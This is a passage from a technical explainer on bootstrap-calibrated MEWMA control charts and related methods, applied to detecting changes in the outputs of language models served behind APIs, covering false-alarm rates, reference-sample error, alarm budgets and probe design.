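Wu and Apley's derivation assumes that the out-of-bag scores relate to the refitted predictor exactly as new scores relate to the original predictor. They call this "the typical bootstrap assumption". Formally, the joint distribution of the scores, their mean, their covariance and the fitted parameters is the same in both cases. Below, we check this by hand for the simplest possible chart, which monitors the mean of one feature. This calculation is not in their paper.

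Suppose the feature is answer length, with variance σ², and the predictor is the average length in the reference sample. The score is then proportional to the difference between an answer's length and that average. Let *N*_i be the number of times a bootstrap sample contains observation *x*_i. The refitted average is *m* = Σ*N*_i*x*_i/*n*. Let *o* be the average of the *n*₀ out-of-bag observations. The simulated streams have mean *o*, but the simulated chart is centered at *m*, so the streams have a lasting shift of *o* − *m*. According to the formula for *k*, the variance of this shift should be 3.72σ²/*n*.

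To find the actual variance, write *o* − *m* as a weighted sum of the observations. An out-of-bag observation has weight 1/*n*₀, and any other has weight −*N*_i/*n*. Now hold the pattern of draws fixed and imagine new reference data. The observations are independent, so the variance of the sum is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

Var(*o* − *m*) = σ² × [1/*n*₀ + Σ*N*_i²/*n*²]

There is no cross term because no observation belongs to both groups. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) uses the same fact in a proof about the .632 estimator: given the draws, the omitted observations are independent of the fit.

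The first term in the brackets is 1/(0.368*n*), or 2.72/*n*, as in Wu and Apley. Each count *N*_i has a mean of 1 and a variance of almost 1, so its average square is about 2 and the sum of the squares is about 2*n*. The second term is therefore about 2/*n*, and the total is about 4.72σ²/*n*.

The missing 1/*n* comes from repeated observations. An observation that appears three times in a bootstrap sample adds no more information than one that appears once, but it gets three times the weight in the average. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) uses a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, *n*²/Σ*N*_i², which gives about *n*/2 for a bootstrap sample of *n* entries, in agreement with Efron's half-sample result. The variance of the refitted average around the true mean is therefore 2σ²/*n*, twice that of the original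 average.

The calculation gives the same answer for a developer, who has one reference sample and redraws only the bootstrap samples. With the data fixed, *m* varies around the reference average with variance σ²/*n*, the figure in Wu and Apley's derivation. The out-of-bag observations are a random 36.8% of the reference sample, drawn without replacement, so the variance of *o* is 0.632σ²/(0.368*n*), or 1.72σ²/*n*. These variances add up to only 2.72σ²/*n*, but *m* and *o* are also negatively correlated. If the draw happens to leave out many long answers, *o* is high, and the remaining answers are shorter than average, so *m* is low. For every unit that *o* is above the reference average, *m* is on average 0.368/0.632, or 0.58, below it. The covariance is therefore −0.58 × 1.72σ²/*n*, or −σ²/*n*. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the variances gives the variance of the difference,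 (1 + 1.72 + 2)σ²/*n*, which is again 4.72σ²/*n*.

The correlation between the two averages is about −0.76. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe the same effect in cross-validation. When one case is held out at a time, the average label of the remaining cases is perfectly negatively correlated with the held-out case's label. They built a useless predictor that only returned the negative of the training average, and it ranked the held-out cases perfectly. The effect weakened as they held out more cases but was still detectable with 100 held out from data sets of 250 to 300.

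The result also holds approximately for smoothly fitted parameters other than averages. To the same first-order approximation that Wu and Apley use, the error in any such parameter is proportional to an average of the scores in the bootstrap sample, so the same algebra applies with scores in place of answer lengths. Strong regularization of the parameters towards zero would change the numbers.

If 4.72 is right, dividing by *k* removes most, but not all, of the excess variance. In the long run the corrected limit remains too high by a factor of (*n* + 4.72*w*)/(*n* + 3.72*w*). The last column of the table gives the false-alarm rate this would produce for two normal scores when the target is 0.001.

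| λ | *n* | Corrected limit too high by | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 21% | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 7% | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 1% | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 7% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 1% | 0.0009 |

This error is small with a few thousand observations or more, and it is in the cautious direction. It is more serious at *n* = 200, where the chart would give about a quarter of the intended false alarms and lose some sensitivity. Replacing 3.72 with 4.72 in the formula for *k* should remove the bias, but a developer should confirm this by simulation before relying on it. The table omits errors in the covariance matrix and noise from using a limited number of refits, either of which could raise the false alarm rate.

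### The linear experiment

Wu and Apley tested the method on two simulated systems, neither of which involves a language model. The first is the linear regression on which the split-sample limit did so badly. Its 2,000 reference observations follow the line *y* = 16*x* + 5 plus normal noise with variance 16, and the fit is slightly regularized.

To measure false alarms, they computed a bootstrap limit from each of 50 reference samples and ran each chart over 1,000 new observations from the same line. They report a false-alarm rate close to the intended 0.001 with the bootstrap limit, compared with more than 0.06 with the split-sample limit.

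Fifty charts provide much better evidence for the second of these results than for the first. The share of charts above their limits at any one time can only be a multiple of 2%, so a share above 6% means at least four charts. This would almost never happen if the true rate were 0.001, so the split-sample limit was far too low. The size of the error is less certain, because four charts out of fifty is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%, and the figure comes from the part of the curve where the share was highest.

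A rate of 0.001, on the other hand, is too small to measure at any single time with fifty charts. Pooling all 1,000 times gives 50,000 chart values, of which about 50 should be above the limit. But false alarms cluster, and with λ = 0.01 they come something like ten at a time. So we should expect about five false-alarm episodes in the whole experiment, and there could easily be two or eight. The experiment rules out a rate of 0.01, but it can't distinguish 0.001 from the 0.0006 that the calculation above predicts for this case.

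Wu and Apley also showed that the chart detects a change. After 200 observations from the original line, they drew half of the new observations, chosen at random, from a second line, *y* = 12*x* + 3. The change is hard to see in a scatter plot because the two lines are close. In the run they present as typical, the chart raised its alarm at observation 258, the 58th after the change.

That delay is about what the chart's theory predicts. The change lowers the average intercept by 1 and the average slope by 2. Relative to the noise, this shifts the scores by 0.56 standard deviations, slightly more than the half-deviation shift in the earlier worked example. At λ = 0.01, the expected T² would pass the equivalent of that example's limit of 13.8 after 57 observations. The match is this close partly by luck, since the time of a single alarm varies a good deal from run to run.

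### The oscillator experiment

The second system is two masses joined by nonlinear springs. The predictor is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units, which estimates the system's energy from the masses' positions and velocities. The chart monitors the five parameters of the network's last layer. The reference sample has 3,000 observations, and λ and α are the same as before. The change increases one mass by 10%, the other by 20% and the stiffness of one spring by 30%.

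This change began at observation 201. In typical runs, the chart detected it at observation 225 when the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.03, and at observation 307 when the standard deviation was 0.3. In the noisier run, T² sometimes fell back below the limit after the first alarm, so an auditor who checked only occasionally could have seen no alarm.

This experiment tests the false-alarm rate much better than the other one. Wu and Apley ran 8,000 monitoring streams at each of two noise levels, 0.03 and 0.20, and again found a rate close to 0.001 before the change. At that rate, about eight of the 8,000 charts should be above the limit at any one time. The count will usually be between 3 and 14, which corresponds to rates between 0.0004 and 0.0018. Averaging over the 200 observations before the change narrows this range considerably, so a large error in the bootstrap limit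 would have been obvious. But a true rate of 0.0007 or 0.0008, which is roughly what the extra 1/*n* implies by the end of the in-control period, would still count as close to 0.001.

Those 200 observations are only about two memory lengths of a chart with λ = 0.01. By the end, the variance from the stream has reached 98% of its long-run value, but the variance from errors in the fit has reached only 75%. The limit is therefore close to its final level but still changing, and the experiment can't show how the chart behaves over the thousands of observations that a developer would collect in months of monitoring. In the linear experiment, the in-control charts ran for 1,000 observations, but there were too few charts to measure a rate this small.

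The result in the noisier setting is good evidence that the method tolerates noise, but weaker evidence that it tolerates a predictor that misses the shape of the relation, as a developer's small model of a chatbot's behaviour probably would. Wu and Apley take the result as evidence that the limit remains accurate under severe misspecification, meaning that the predictor has the wrong form, but noise makes predictions poor even when the form is right. The network explained about 93% of the variance in energy when the noise was 0.03 and 11% when it was 0.3. A predictor that captured the relation perfectly would show nearly the same drop, because the noise variance is a hundred times larger.

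The two experiments also don't test the correction where it is large. The long-run value of *k* is 1.25 with 2,000 reference observations and 1.17 with 3,000, and in the oscillator experiment *k* had reached only 1.13 when the in-control period ended. A developer with 200 reference observations and the same λ would rely on a factor of 2.36, from a formula that is least accurate at that size.

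## Which false-alarm rate does the bootstrap limit control?

Wu and Apley designed their limit to hold what they call the marginal pointwise false-alarm rate at α. The rate is pointwise because it applies to each observation separately, not to a month or a year of monitoring, and marginal because it is averaged over all the reference samples the developer might have collected. An auditor runs one chart for a long time from one reference sample, so her false-alarm rate can be several times higher or lower than α.

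The size of the difference is easiest to see in a simple case: one normally distributed feature, a chart that raises an alarm only when the average is too high, λ = 0.01 and α = 0.001. Figures below without a named source are hand calculations for this case, not results from Wu and Apley's paper.

### From one check to a whole run

Independent checks at α = 0.001 would give a mean wait of 1,000 observations before a false alarm. The wait is longer on this chart because each value of the moving average puts 99% of its weight on the previous value, which makes false alarms cluster.

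To find the mean wait, divide the settled average by its standard deviation. The result is standard normal at any one time, and two values *d* observations apart have a correlation of 0.99^*d*. The continuous random path with these properties is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Its mean time to climb from zero to a level *b* is, to a close approximation for small λ,

mean wait = (1/λ) × ∫₀^*b* Φ(*u*)/φ(*u*) d*u*

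where φ is the normal density and Φ(*u*) is the probability that a normal variable falls below *u*. One normal value in a thousand exceeds 3.09, so *b* is 3.09. The integral is then about 110, and the mean wait is about 11,000 observations. For high limits, 1/(λ*b*φ(*b*)) is a good shortcut and gives 9,600.

The real chart has only one value per observation, so it misses any peak between observations and its mean wait is somewhat longer. The usual correction increases *b* by 0.58 times the standard deviation of one step, which is 0.14 here. With *b* = 3.17, the mean wait is about 14,000 observations. For a T² chart on two normal features, the same method gives about 11,000.

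Published tables show the same gap at larger values of λ. *Guaranteed in-control performance of the EWMA chart for monitoring the mean* (Diko, Chakraborti and Does, 2019) lists the limits that give a chosen average run length when the in-control mean and variance are known. For a two-sided chart with λ = 0.1 and an average run length of 200, the limit is 2.454 standard deviations. A normal variable is beyond that limit 1.4% of the time, so a designer who assumed independence would expect a false alarm every 71 observations on average. The corrected formula, adapted to two sides, gives 194. With λ = 1, the chart has no memory, so assuming independence gives the correct value of 200.

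For someone who checks hourly at λ = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the chance of a false alarm within a year is therefore about 47%, whereas the formula that assumes independence gives a near certainty. The charted statistic is still above its limit for one hour in a thousand on average, but those hours come in clusters of about fourteen. An auditor who sets α = 0.001 to get one false alarm per 1,000 observations has a much less sensitive chart than she intended.

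Wu and Apley acknowledge that designers often prefer to fix the average run length. They chose the pointwise rate because they considered it "computationally prohibitive" to simulate run lengths with a nested bootstrap at each time step. This seems too pessimistic about computing time, because the refits take most of it and don't have to be repeated for longer streams. Since the limit settles, a developer could hold it constant and record when each simulated stream first crosses it.

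The correction factor *k* is a more serious obstacle because it gives the simulated averages the right variance at each time but not the right persistence. With 2,000 reference observations, fitting error, which lasts for the whole stream, accounts for about 9% of the variance of the live average. In the simulation, errors that last that long account for about 30%, and dividing everything by √*k* doesn't change that share. Some simulated streams would therefore alarm too early and others too late, so a bootstrap for run lengths would need its own correction.

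### Limits that hold over a whole run

One way to control false alarms over the whole run is to fix the conditional false-alarm rate, the probability of a false alarm at a given time if there has been none before. If this rate is α at every time, the run length has a geometric distribution with mean 1/α, as it would with independent checks. The idea goes back to *Alarm rates for quality control charts* (Margavio, Conerly and colleagues, 1995), which proposed choosing limits by the pattern of false-alarm rates over time as well as by the average run length.

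Aytaçoğlu, Driscoll and Woodall (2023) explain how to compute such limits in *Design of adaptive EWMA control charts using the conditional false alarm rate*. They simulate one observation for each of 500,000 in-control charts and set the first limit at the value that a fraction α of the charts exceed. They discard those charts, simulate the next observation for the rest, and set the second limit the same way, repeating these steps for each later limit. Aytaçoğlu, Driscoll and Woodall (2021) apply the method to the multivariate chart in *Controlling the conditional false alarm rate for the MEWMA control chart*, assuming that the covariance matrix is known.

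The choice matters most at the start of monitoring. A chart with a constant limit rarely alarms early because its average starts at zero. One of Aytaçoğlu and colleagues' examples is an adaptive chart with a smoothing parameter of 0.0137 and an average run length of about 500. A tenth of the charts had given a false alarm by observation 81 with a constant limit, and by observation 53 with the conditional limits.

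Wu and Apley's limit has the opposite pattern. It starts low and rises with the variance of the average, so the conditional rate is 0.001 at the first observation and falls to about 0.00007 as the values become more correlated. Roughly 2% of charts would give a false alarm in their first 100 observations, compared with 0.7% in any later 100. An auditor who restarts her chart often will therefore see false alarms at a higher rate than the long-run one.

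Simulating the limits requires an in-control distribution to simulate from, and nobody knows the distribution of a language model's outputs. QT-EWMA, a method that Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi, in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams Controlling False Alarms*, developed for this problem, avoids the difficulty with a histogram. It divides the space of features into 32 bins that each contain the same number of reference observations, then keeps an EWMA of the proportion of new observations in each bin. If *Z*_j is that average for bin *j* and π_j is the proportion expected there, the plotted statistic is

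*T* = Σ_j (*Z*_j − π_j)²/π_j

The in-control distribution of this statistic does not depend on the data's distribution or the number of features. Frittoli and colleagues could therefore compute the limits once, from a million simulated reference samples of 4,096 normal observations each, and reuse them for any data. At each time they count only the simulated charts that have not yet alarmed, so the average run length is 1/α.

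Frittoli and colleagues tested QT-EWMA on simulated data, seven standard classification data sets and recordings of insects' wingbeats. Its average run lengths were close to the targets, which ranged from 500 to 5,000. They describe two older methods as failing at high targets, one of which had computed its limits by bootstrap from a fairly small reference sample. QT-EWMA was also among the fastest to detect changes in the real data, but on simulated data with 32 features it was slower than a kernel-based method. It cannot detect a change that only rearranges observations within a bin. It also needs data without many repeated values, so Frittoli and colleagues added slight noise to four of the data sets. A developer who monitors refusals, recorded as 0 or 1, would have to do something similar.

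Averaging over separate batches is a cruder solution. The batches don't overlap, so converting α to run length is simple. With batches of 50 outputs and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per batch, the mean wait for a false alarm is 5,000 outputs. But a batch chart uses no data from before the current batch. In Frittoli and colleagues' experiments, QT-EWMA consistently outperformed a batch test based on the same histogram.

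An auditor with a fixed contract may care only about the chance of any false alarm before the contract ends. *Bootstrapping sequential change-point tests* (Kirch, 2008) sets the limit to control that chance. Kirch draws an artificial reference sample and an artificial monitoring period from the real reference sample, records the largest value that the test statistic reaches, and repeats this many times. The limit is the value that this maximum exceeds in a fraction α of the repetitions. Her statistic is a cumulative sum for detecting a change in the mean of one quantity, not a MEWMA. She tested monitoring periods up to ten times as long as the reference sample. That range would cover a year of hourly checks after 2,000 reference observations, but her own reference samples had at most 50. The guarantee covers only the chosen monitoring period. A MEWMA chart with a constant limit will eventually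 give a false alarm if left running, unlike the e-processes described later.

### The luck of the reference sample

The limits from Wu and Apley's bootstrap, QT-EWMA and Kirch's test all give the right false-alarm rate on average over reference samples. Wu and Apley generated a new reference sample for every chart, so their experiments check the same average. Someone with only one reference sample may get a chart whose false-alarm rate is much higher or lower than that average.

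Suppose again that the chart monitors one feature with variance 1, from *n* = 2,000 reference observations. At λ = 0.01, the variance of the settled average around the true mean is λ/(2 − λ), or 0.00503. The reference mean has its own error, with variance 1/*n*, or 0.0005. A limit that is right on average must allow for both, so it is

3.09 × √(0.00503 + 0.0005) = 0.230

Once the auditor has collected her sample, the error in its mean is fixed. Only the stream's average still varies, with a standard deviation of 0.0709 (√0.00503). If the reference mean is exactly right, the limit is 3.24 standard deviations away (0.230/0.0709), and the false-alarm rate is 0.0006. If the reference mean is two standard errors too low, every new average appears 0.045 too high (2/√2,000). The limit is then 2.61 standard deviations away ((0.230 − 0.045)/0.0709), and the rate is 0.0045.

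| Error in the reference mean | Pointwise false-alarm rate | Mean wait for a false alarm (observations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors too low | 0.0045 | 4,000 |
| 1 standard error too low | 0.0017 | 9,000 |
| None | 0.0006 | 21,000 |
| 1 standard error too high | 0.0002 | 57,000 |
| 2 standard errors too high | 0.00005 | 170,000 |

About two thirds of reference samples give a false-alarm rate below 0.001, and a minority with much higher rates raise the average. The auditor can't tell which kind of sample she has without knowing the true mean. The rates vary far more when the sample is small. At *n* = 200, the rate is 0.000006 if the reference mean is exactly right and 0.009 if it is two standard errors too low.

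On a chart that detects only increases, a reference mean that is too high reduces false alarms but also makes the chart slower to detect a real increase. A T² chart reacts to changes in both directions, so an error in either direction brings the average closer to the limit on one side. For one feature and 2,000 observations, the T² chart's false-alarm rate is about 0.0006 when the reference mean is exact and 0.0024 when it is two standard errors too high or too low.

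So if a developer takes the limit from a table for known parameters but uses estimates, any error in the estimated mean makes false alarms more frequent. Errors in the estimated covariance matrix can make them more or less frequent. Jones, Champ and Rigdon found in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* that estimation can make false alarms substantially more frequent and also make a one-feature chart less sensitive to real changes. Mahmoud and Maravelakis (2010) showed by simulation in *The Performance of the MEWMA Control Chart when Parameters are Estimated* that errors in the mean and covariance also affect the multivariate chart.

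Champ and Jones-Farmer (2007), in *Properties of Multivariate Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, give a result that makes these effects easier to study. For most of the T², MEWMA and cumulative-sum charts they examined, the run length depends on the true mean and covariance only through the statistical distance of the shift, as long as the covariance hasn't changed. This is the same scaled distance as in the known-parameter case, and it is zero when the process is in control. A designer with normal data can therefore simulate uncorrelated features with variance 1 and use the results for any normal features, given the same number of features and reference observations. Score vectors are seldom normal, so this shortcut gives a developer only a rough idea of what to expect.

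### Guaranteeing a minimum for most reference samples

No limit can suit every reference sample, so *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) aims for one that is high enough for most. The developer chooses a minimum performance, such as an average run length of 100, and the share of reference samples for which it must hold, such as 90%.

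The bootstrap uses the reference sample in place of the real distribution, so the developer can see how large an error she would have made by relying on each bootstrap sample.

1. Estimate the chart's parameters from the reference sample, and compute the limit that would give a run length of 100 if the sample represented the in-control distribution perfectly.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and estimate the parameters again. Compute the limit that someone with only this bootstrap sample would choose.
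3. Keep those parameters, but compute the limit that would really give a run length of 100 on data from the full reference sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Find the margin that would have made the chosen limit high enough in 90% of the repetitions, and add it to the limit from step 1.

Gandy and Kvaløy recommend working with the logarithm of the limit, which makes the guarantee more accurate in small samples. The quantile used in the code is also worth checking. When the differences are computed as the limit from step 2 minus the limit from step 3, the printed algorithm uses the 90% quantile, but the definition and the proof use the 10% quantile, which is the one that raises the limit when subtracted.

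Their main example is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up how far each observation exceeds the reference mean plus an allowance and resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative. They designed it to detect an increase of one standard deviation, with a target average run length of 100. Without the margin, only about half of the reference samples produced charts that met the target, and with 50 reference observations, more than a fifth produced charts with an average run length below 50. With the margin, about 90% produced charts that met the target.

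The bootstrap can draw from a fitted normal distribution or directly from the observations. The normal version failed when the data were exponential, while the direct version did well, particularly with 500 observations. With 50 normally distributed observations, the direct version achieved about 87% instead of the nominal 90%.

Gandy and Kvaløy also show that correcting the average run length over all reference samples can make matters worse. A few samples have very long run lengths, which pull the average up. To bring it back down to 100, the designer has to lower the limit slightly, and then even more samples fall short of 100. The table above shows the same skew, with waits ranging from 4,000 to 170,000 observations. Calibrating the average run length of Wu and Apley's chart would run into this problem, so the pointwise rate was perhaps a better choice than their remark about computing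 time suggests.

At *n* = 2,000, the guarantee delays detection only slightly in the one-feature case. To keep the pointwise rate at or below 0.001 for 90% of reference samples, the limit has to allow for a reference mean that is 1.28 standard errors too low, which raises the limit from 0.230 to 0.248. After a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, the expected average would cross the new limit after 68 observations instead of 61.

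The guarantee lengthens detection delay more when the reference sample is small. Gandy and Kvaløy report only a slight increase in delay, but they tested a shift of one standard deviation, which is easy to detect. Diko and colleagues tested smaller shifts on a chart with λ = 0.1, using reference samples of 50 or 100 groups of five measurements. They guaranteed an average run length of 200 for 90% of reference samples. The chart plotted weighted averages of the group means, and the shifts below are in standard errors of a group mean. The delays are medians over reference samples.

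| Shift | Delay with 50 groups: ordinary limit → guaranteed limit | Delay with 100 groups: ordinary limit → guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66 → 198 | 67 → 119 |
| 0.5 | 26 → 48 | 26 → 37 |
| 1 | 11 → 15 | 11 → 13 |

The ordinary limit here does not allow for estimation error, so part of the increase would be necessary anyway. But a threefold delay for the smallest shift is a serious drawback, because detecting small shifts is the reason for using a chart with a long memory. As a compromise, Diko and colleagues suggest that the developer accept a run length somewhat below the target. With 50 groups and a tolerance of 35%, about 20% of reference samples gave a run length below 200, compared with 85% under the ordinary limit.

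A larger reference sample reduces the problem slowly. Diko and colleagues calculate that, with the ordinary limit and λ = 0.1, a developer needs about 4,000 groups to be 90% sure of a run length no more than 10% below 200. No number of groups is enough to be 90% sure of a run length of at least 200, because about half of all estimates give a shorter one even when the sample is huge. Their paper lists the requirement for this case as "more than 10,000" groups.

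Gandy and Kvaløy extend their method to charts based on linear and logistic regression and conjecture that it also works for multivariate data. The method might therefore suit the score-based chart, but they didn't test it there. It would require computing two limits for every refit, each from simulated runs of thousands of observations. This is feasible for a small predictor but much slower than Wu and Apley's calculation.

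### Dividing an alarm budget among many endpoints

An auditor who checks 189 endpoints (separate addresses at which providers serve models) every hour makes about 1.66 million checks a year. At α = 0.001, she should expect about 1,660 readings above the limit each year even if no provider changes anything. Because these readings cluster, they form roughly 120 separate false alarms at λ = 0.01, or about one every three days.

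She would do better to start from the number of false alarms she has time to investigate. Suppose that is twelve a year. Divided equally, that is 0.063 per endpoint, so each chart needs a mean wait of 8,760/0.063, or about 138,000 observations. The corrected formula then gives a limit of 3.8 standard deviations and an α of about 0.00007. If she had ignored the clustering and divided twelve by 1.66 million, she would have chosen an α of 0.000007. Her charts would then give fewer than two false alarms a year and would detect real changes more slowly than necessary.

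She could also divide the budget unequally, giving half to the 20 endpoints that matter most to her and half to the remaining 169.

| | False alarms a year per endpoint | α | Limit (standard deviations) | Observations until a shift of 0.5 takes the expected average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.063 | 0.00007 | 3.8 | 77 |
| 20 important endpoints | 0.3 | 0.0004 | 3.3 | 64 |
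| 169 other endpoints | 0.036 | 0.00004 | 4.0 | 82 |

The important endpoints gain about 13 hours and the others lose about 5. Expected numbers of false alarms add up even if endpoints that share servers tend to alarm together, so the expected total is still twelve.

A stricter auditor might want at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year across all 189 endpoints. She can limit each endpoint's chance of a false alarm that year to 0.05/189, or about 0.00026. This works however the endpoints depend on each other, because the chance that at least one chart alarms can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

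Such small rates are hard to calibrate with the bootstrap. With 20,000 simulated values and α = 0.00007, only one or two values lie above the limit, so its position is mostly due to chance. To have 20 values above it, as in Wu and Apley's examples, the developer would need nearly 300,000 simulated values. The developer would also need many more refits, because streams from the same refit share its errors. Even then, the limit would depend on rare combinations of scores from a pool that might contain only a few hundred distinct scores.

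When many endpoints each have their own reference sample, the sampling errors largely balance out, and the total number of above-limit readings will be close to what the marginal rate predicts. Those readings will be unevenly spread across endpoints, though. With 2,000 reference observations each and one-sided charts at α = 0.001, about half of them would come from the 30 or so endpoints whose reference mean is more than one standard error too low. If the endpoints share one reference sample, as they might when several companies host the same open-weight model, an error in it affects all the charts at once. Gandy and Kvaløy give shared estimates as one of their reasons for preferring a conditional guarantee.

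A budget also gives the auditor a rough check on her whole system. Frittoli and colleagues point out that when the expected number of false alarms is known, a large excess of alarms is evidence that something has changed. With a budget of twelve false alarms a year and independent endpoints, chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one year in fifty.

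## How could such a chart be set up for a model behind an API?

Wu and Apley designed their control limit for a model that the user can fit and differentiate. A developer who calls someone else's language model sees only its outputs, so she must supply her own model for the chart. This can be a small predictor of the outputs, as suggested earlier, or the average of a few measurements. Wu and Apley tried neither on a language model, so the figures below without a named source are hand calculations that assume normally distributed data.

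### A surrogate model or a plain average

Suppose customers send a chatbot all kinds of questions, and the developer wants to know whether the chatbot's answers are getting longer. As a surrogate for the chatbot, she can fit a linear regression that predicts the length of an answer from properties of the prompt, such as its length, language and topic. The chart monitors the regression's score vectors, so it can detect when answers get longer in general or only for prompts in French.

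The surrogate also removes noise. If the prompt's properties explain three quarters of the variance in answer length, the prediction errors have half the standard deviation of the lengths. An update that lengthens every answer by half a standard deviation then shifts the errors by one of their own standard deviations.

Now strip the surrogate down until it predicts the reference mean for every prompt. The score is then just the answer's deviation from that mean, divided by the variance. With several features, the average score is Σ⁻¹*z*, where *z* is the moving average of the plain deviations, and the factor Σ⁻¹ cancels in T²:

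(Σ⁻¹*z*)ᵀ (Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹*z*) = *z*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *z*

Charting output features directly is therefore the same method with the simplest possible surrogate. To refit the predictor in the bootstrap, the developer only has to recompute a mean. This takes almost no time, so the developer can run thousands of refits instead of a hundred.

A surrogate is worth fitting when the developer monitors real traffic, where the prompts vary, but it will never have quite the right form. Wu and Apley argue that the fit then settles on the closest approximation available, and that a change in the real relation usually moves this approximation, so the chart can still detect it. However, the scores of a wrong model average zero only over the mix of prompts in the reference sample, so a change in what customers ask can shift them too. The developer can avoid this problem by using fixed probes, a constant set of prompts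 that she sends repeatedly. Because the inputs never vary, she needs only each probe's own mean.

### What to measure

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends reducing each interaction to a score that measures one property of interest, and computing it from observable outputs because a model's internals are often inaccessible. Obvious candidates are the output's length, whether it is a refusal, and whether its format is valid. Token probabilities are often unavailable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, got them from only 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

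The chart could also track other features of the text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) used word categories, sentiment and vocabulary variety to tell five OpenAI models apart. Distinguishing separate models is easier than noticing a small update to one of them, but these features take little compute.

A coarse feature misses some changes. If the developer records only whether answers are correct, the chart can't detect an update that replaces one kind of wrong answer with another. Very fine features can fail on small samples, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing*. A test of whether two answers are identical can in principle detect any change, but a small sample of long answers may contain no duplicates. As a compromise, they count the positions at which two answers have the same character or token.

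Each extra feature raises the control limit, which is a reason not to chart everything. The table shows the effect at λ = 0.1 for uncorrelated features when an update shifts only one of them, by one standard deviation.

| Features on the chart | Control limit for α = 0.001 | Expected T² long after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 20 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 23 |
| 20 | 45.3 | 39 |
| 100 | 149.4 | 119 |

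With four features, the expected T² ends up above the limit. With twenty it never gets there.

The covariance matrix is also harder to estimate with many features. With 100 features and 336 reference observations, errors in the estimated matrix make T² about 43% too high on average. If there are as many features as observations, the matrix has no inverse. With bootstrap samples, this happens at about 212 features, because a bootstrap sample from 336 observations contains only about 212 distinct ones.

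One alternative is to test each feature separately and combine the results. Dima and colleagues consider Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values but, unlike T², doesn't account for correlation between features. If two features are duplicates, a test that combines them with a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.001 has an actual rate of about 0.01.

### Why a full round of probes should be one observation

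Each fixed probe has its own mean. For example, "Name the capital of France" always gets a shorter answer than "Explain how a bill becomes law." Suppose differences between 25 probes account for 90% of the variance in answer length, and the developer charts the answers one at a time, as if they were independent draws from one distribution. Her limit then allows for the full variance. But each round contains every probe exactly once, so the differences between probes nearly cancel in a long average. At λ = 0.01, the average at the end of a round has only about a tenth of the variance she allowed for. Her limit is roughly ten times too high, and a change has to be about three times as large to reach it.

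Wu and Apley suggest shuffling the observations in a batch before charting them one by one. That is reasonable for a batch of independent customers, but it doesn't help here because every batch still contains the same 25 prompts.

The solution is to turn each round into a single observation. For each probe, the developer subtracts that probe's reference mean from the new answer's features, and then averages these deviations over the round:

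*x*_t = (1/*m*) Σ_j (*f*_tj − *f̄*_j)

Here *m* is the number of probes, *f*_tj holds the features of the answer to probe *j* in round *t*, and *f̄*_j is the reference mean for that probe. She bootstraps by resampling whole rounds, because answers from the same round share the state of the servers at that hour and the estimate should include this shared variation. An average of 25 deviations is also closer to normally distributed than a single deviation is. Subtracting each probe's own mean helps when a request fails. If the probe with the longest answer times out, for example, the answers in that round don't appear to have become shorter.

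The reference sample now consists of rounds, so two weeks of hourly checks give only 336 observations instead of 8,400, but each observation is more precise. If the answers within a round are independent, a shift of one standard deviation of the round average equals only a fifth of a standard deviation of a single answer.

Averaging can also hide a change. If an update makes half the answers longer and the other half shorter, the round average may not change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing old and new answers separately for each prompt and adding up the distances, so that opposite changes can't cancel. Gao and colleagues also compare answers only within the same prompt. On a MEWMA chart, the developer can group similar probes and make each group's average a separate feature, though the added features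 raise the limit.

### Features that hardly vary

Suppose every output in the reference sample was valid JSON, the data format her application expects. The feature that records whether an output is valid JSON then has zero variance, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Zhang and colleagues consider dropping the directions in which the data barely vary, but the chart then can't detect changes in them. They prefer to add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, as Wu and Apley do, and choose the smallest constant that keeps the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue below 10,000.

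That constant determines how the chart responds to invalid outputs. If the other features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the constant is about 0.0001. At λ = 0.1, one invalid output in a round of 25 adds about 3 to T², and three in the same round add 27, which is enough for an alarm. The developer may accept this sensitivity, but it has little to do with the false-alarm rate she chose. A separate rule for rare failures, such as an alarm at three in one day, is easier to understand and calibrate.

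Refusals cause a milder version of the same problem. If a model refuses 1% of the probes, most rounds contain no refusals, and the average is far from normally distributed. Zhang and colleagues' credit data were similarly imbalanced, with only 1.8% of customers defaulting, so they gave each default 7.5 times the weight of a non-default. This keeps the defaults from having too little influence on the fit, but it adds no information, because there are still only 3,536 of them.

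Unlike a credit company, the developer of an API monitor can choose her inputs. For a binary outcome with probability *p*, a small change in the log-odds shifts the mean, and the square of that shift divided by the variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). A prompt that the model refuses half the time is therefore about 25 times as informative as one that it refuses 1% of the time.

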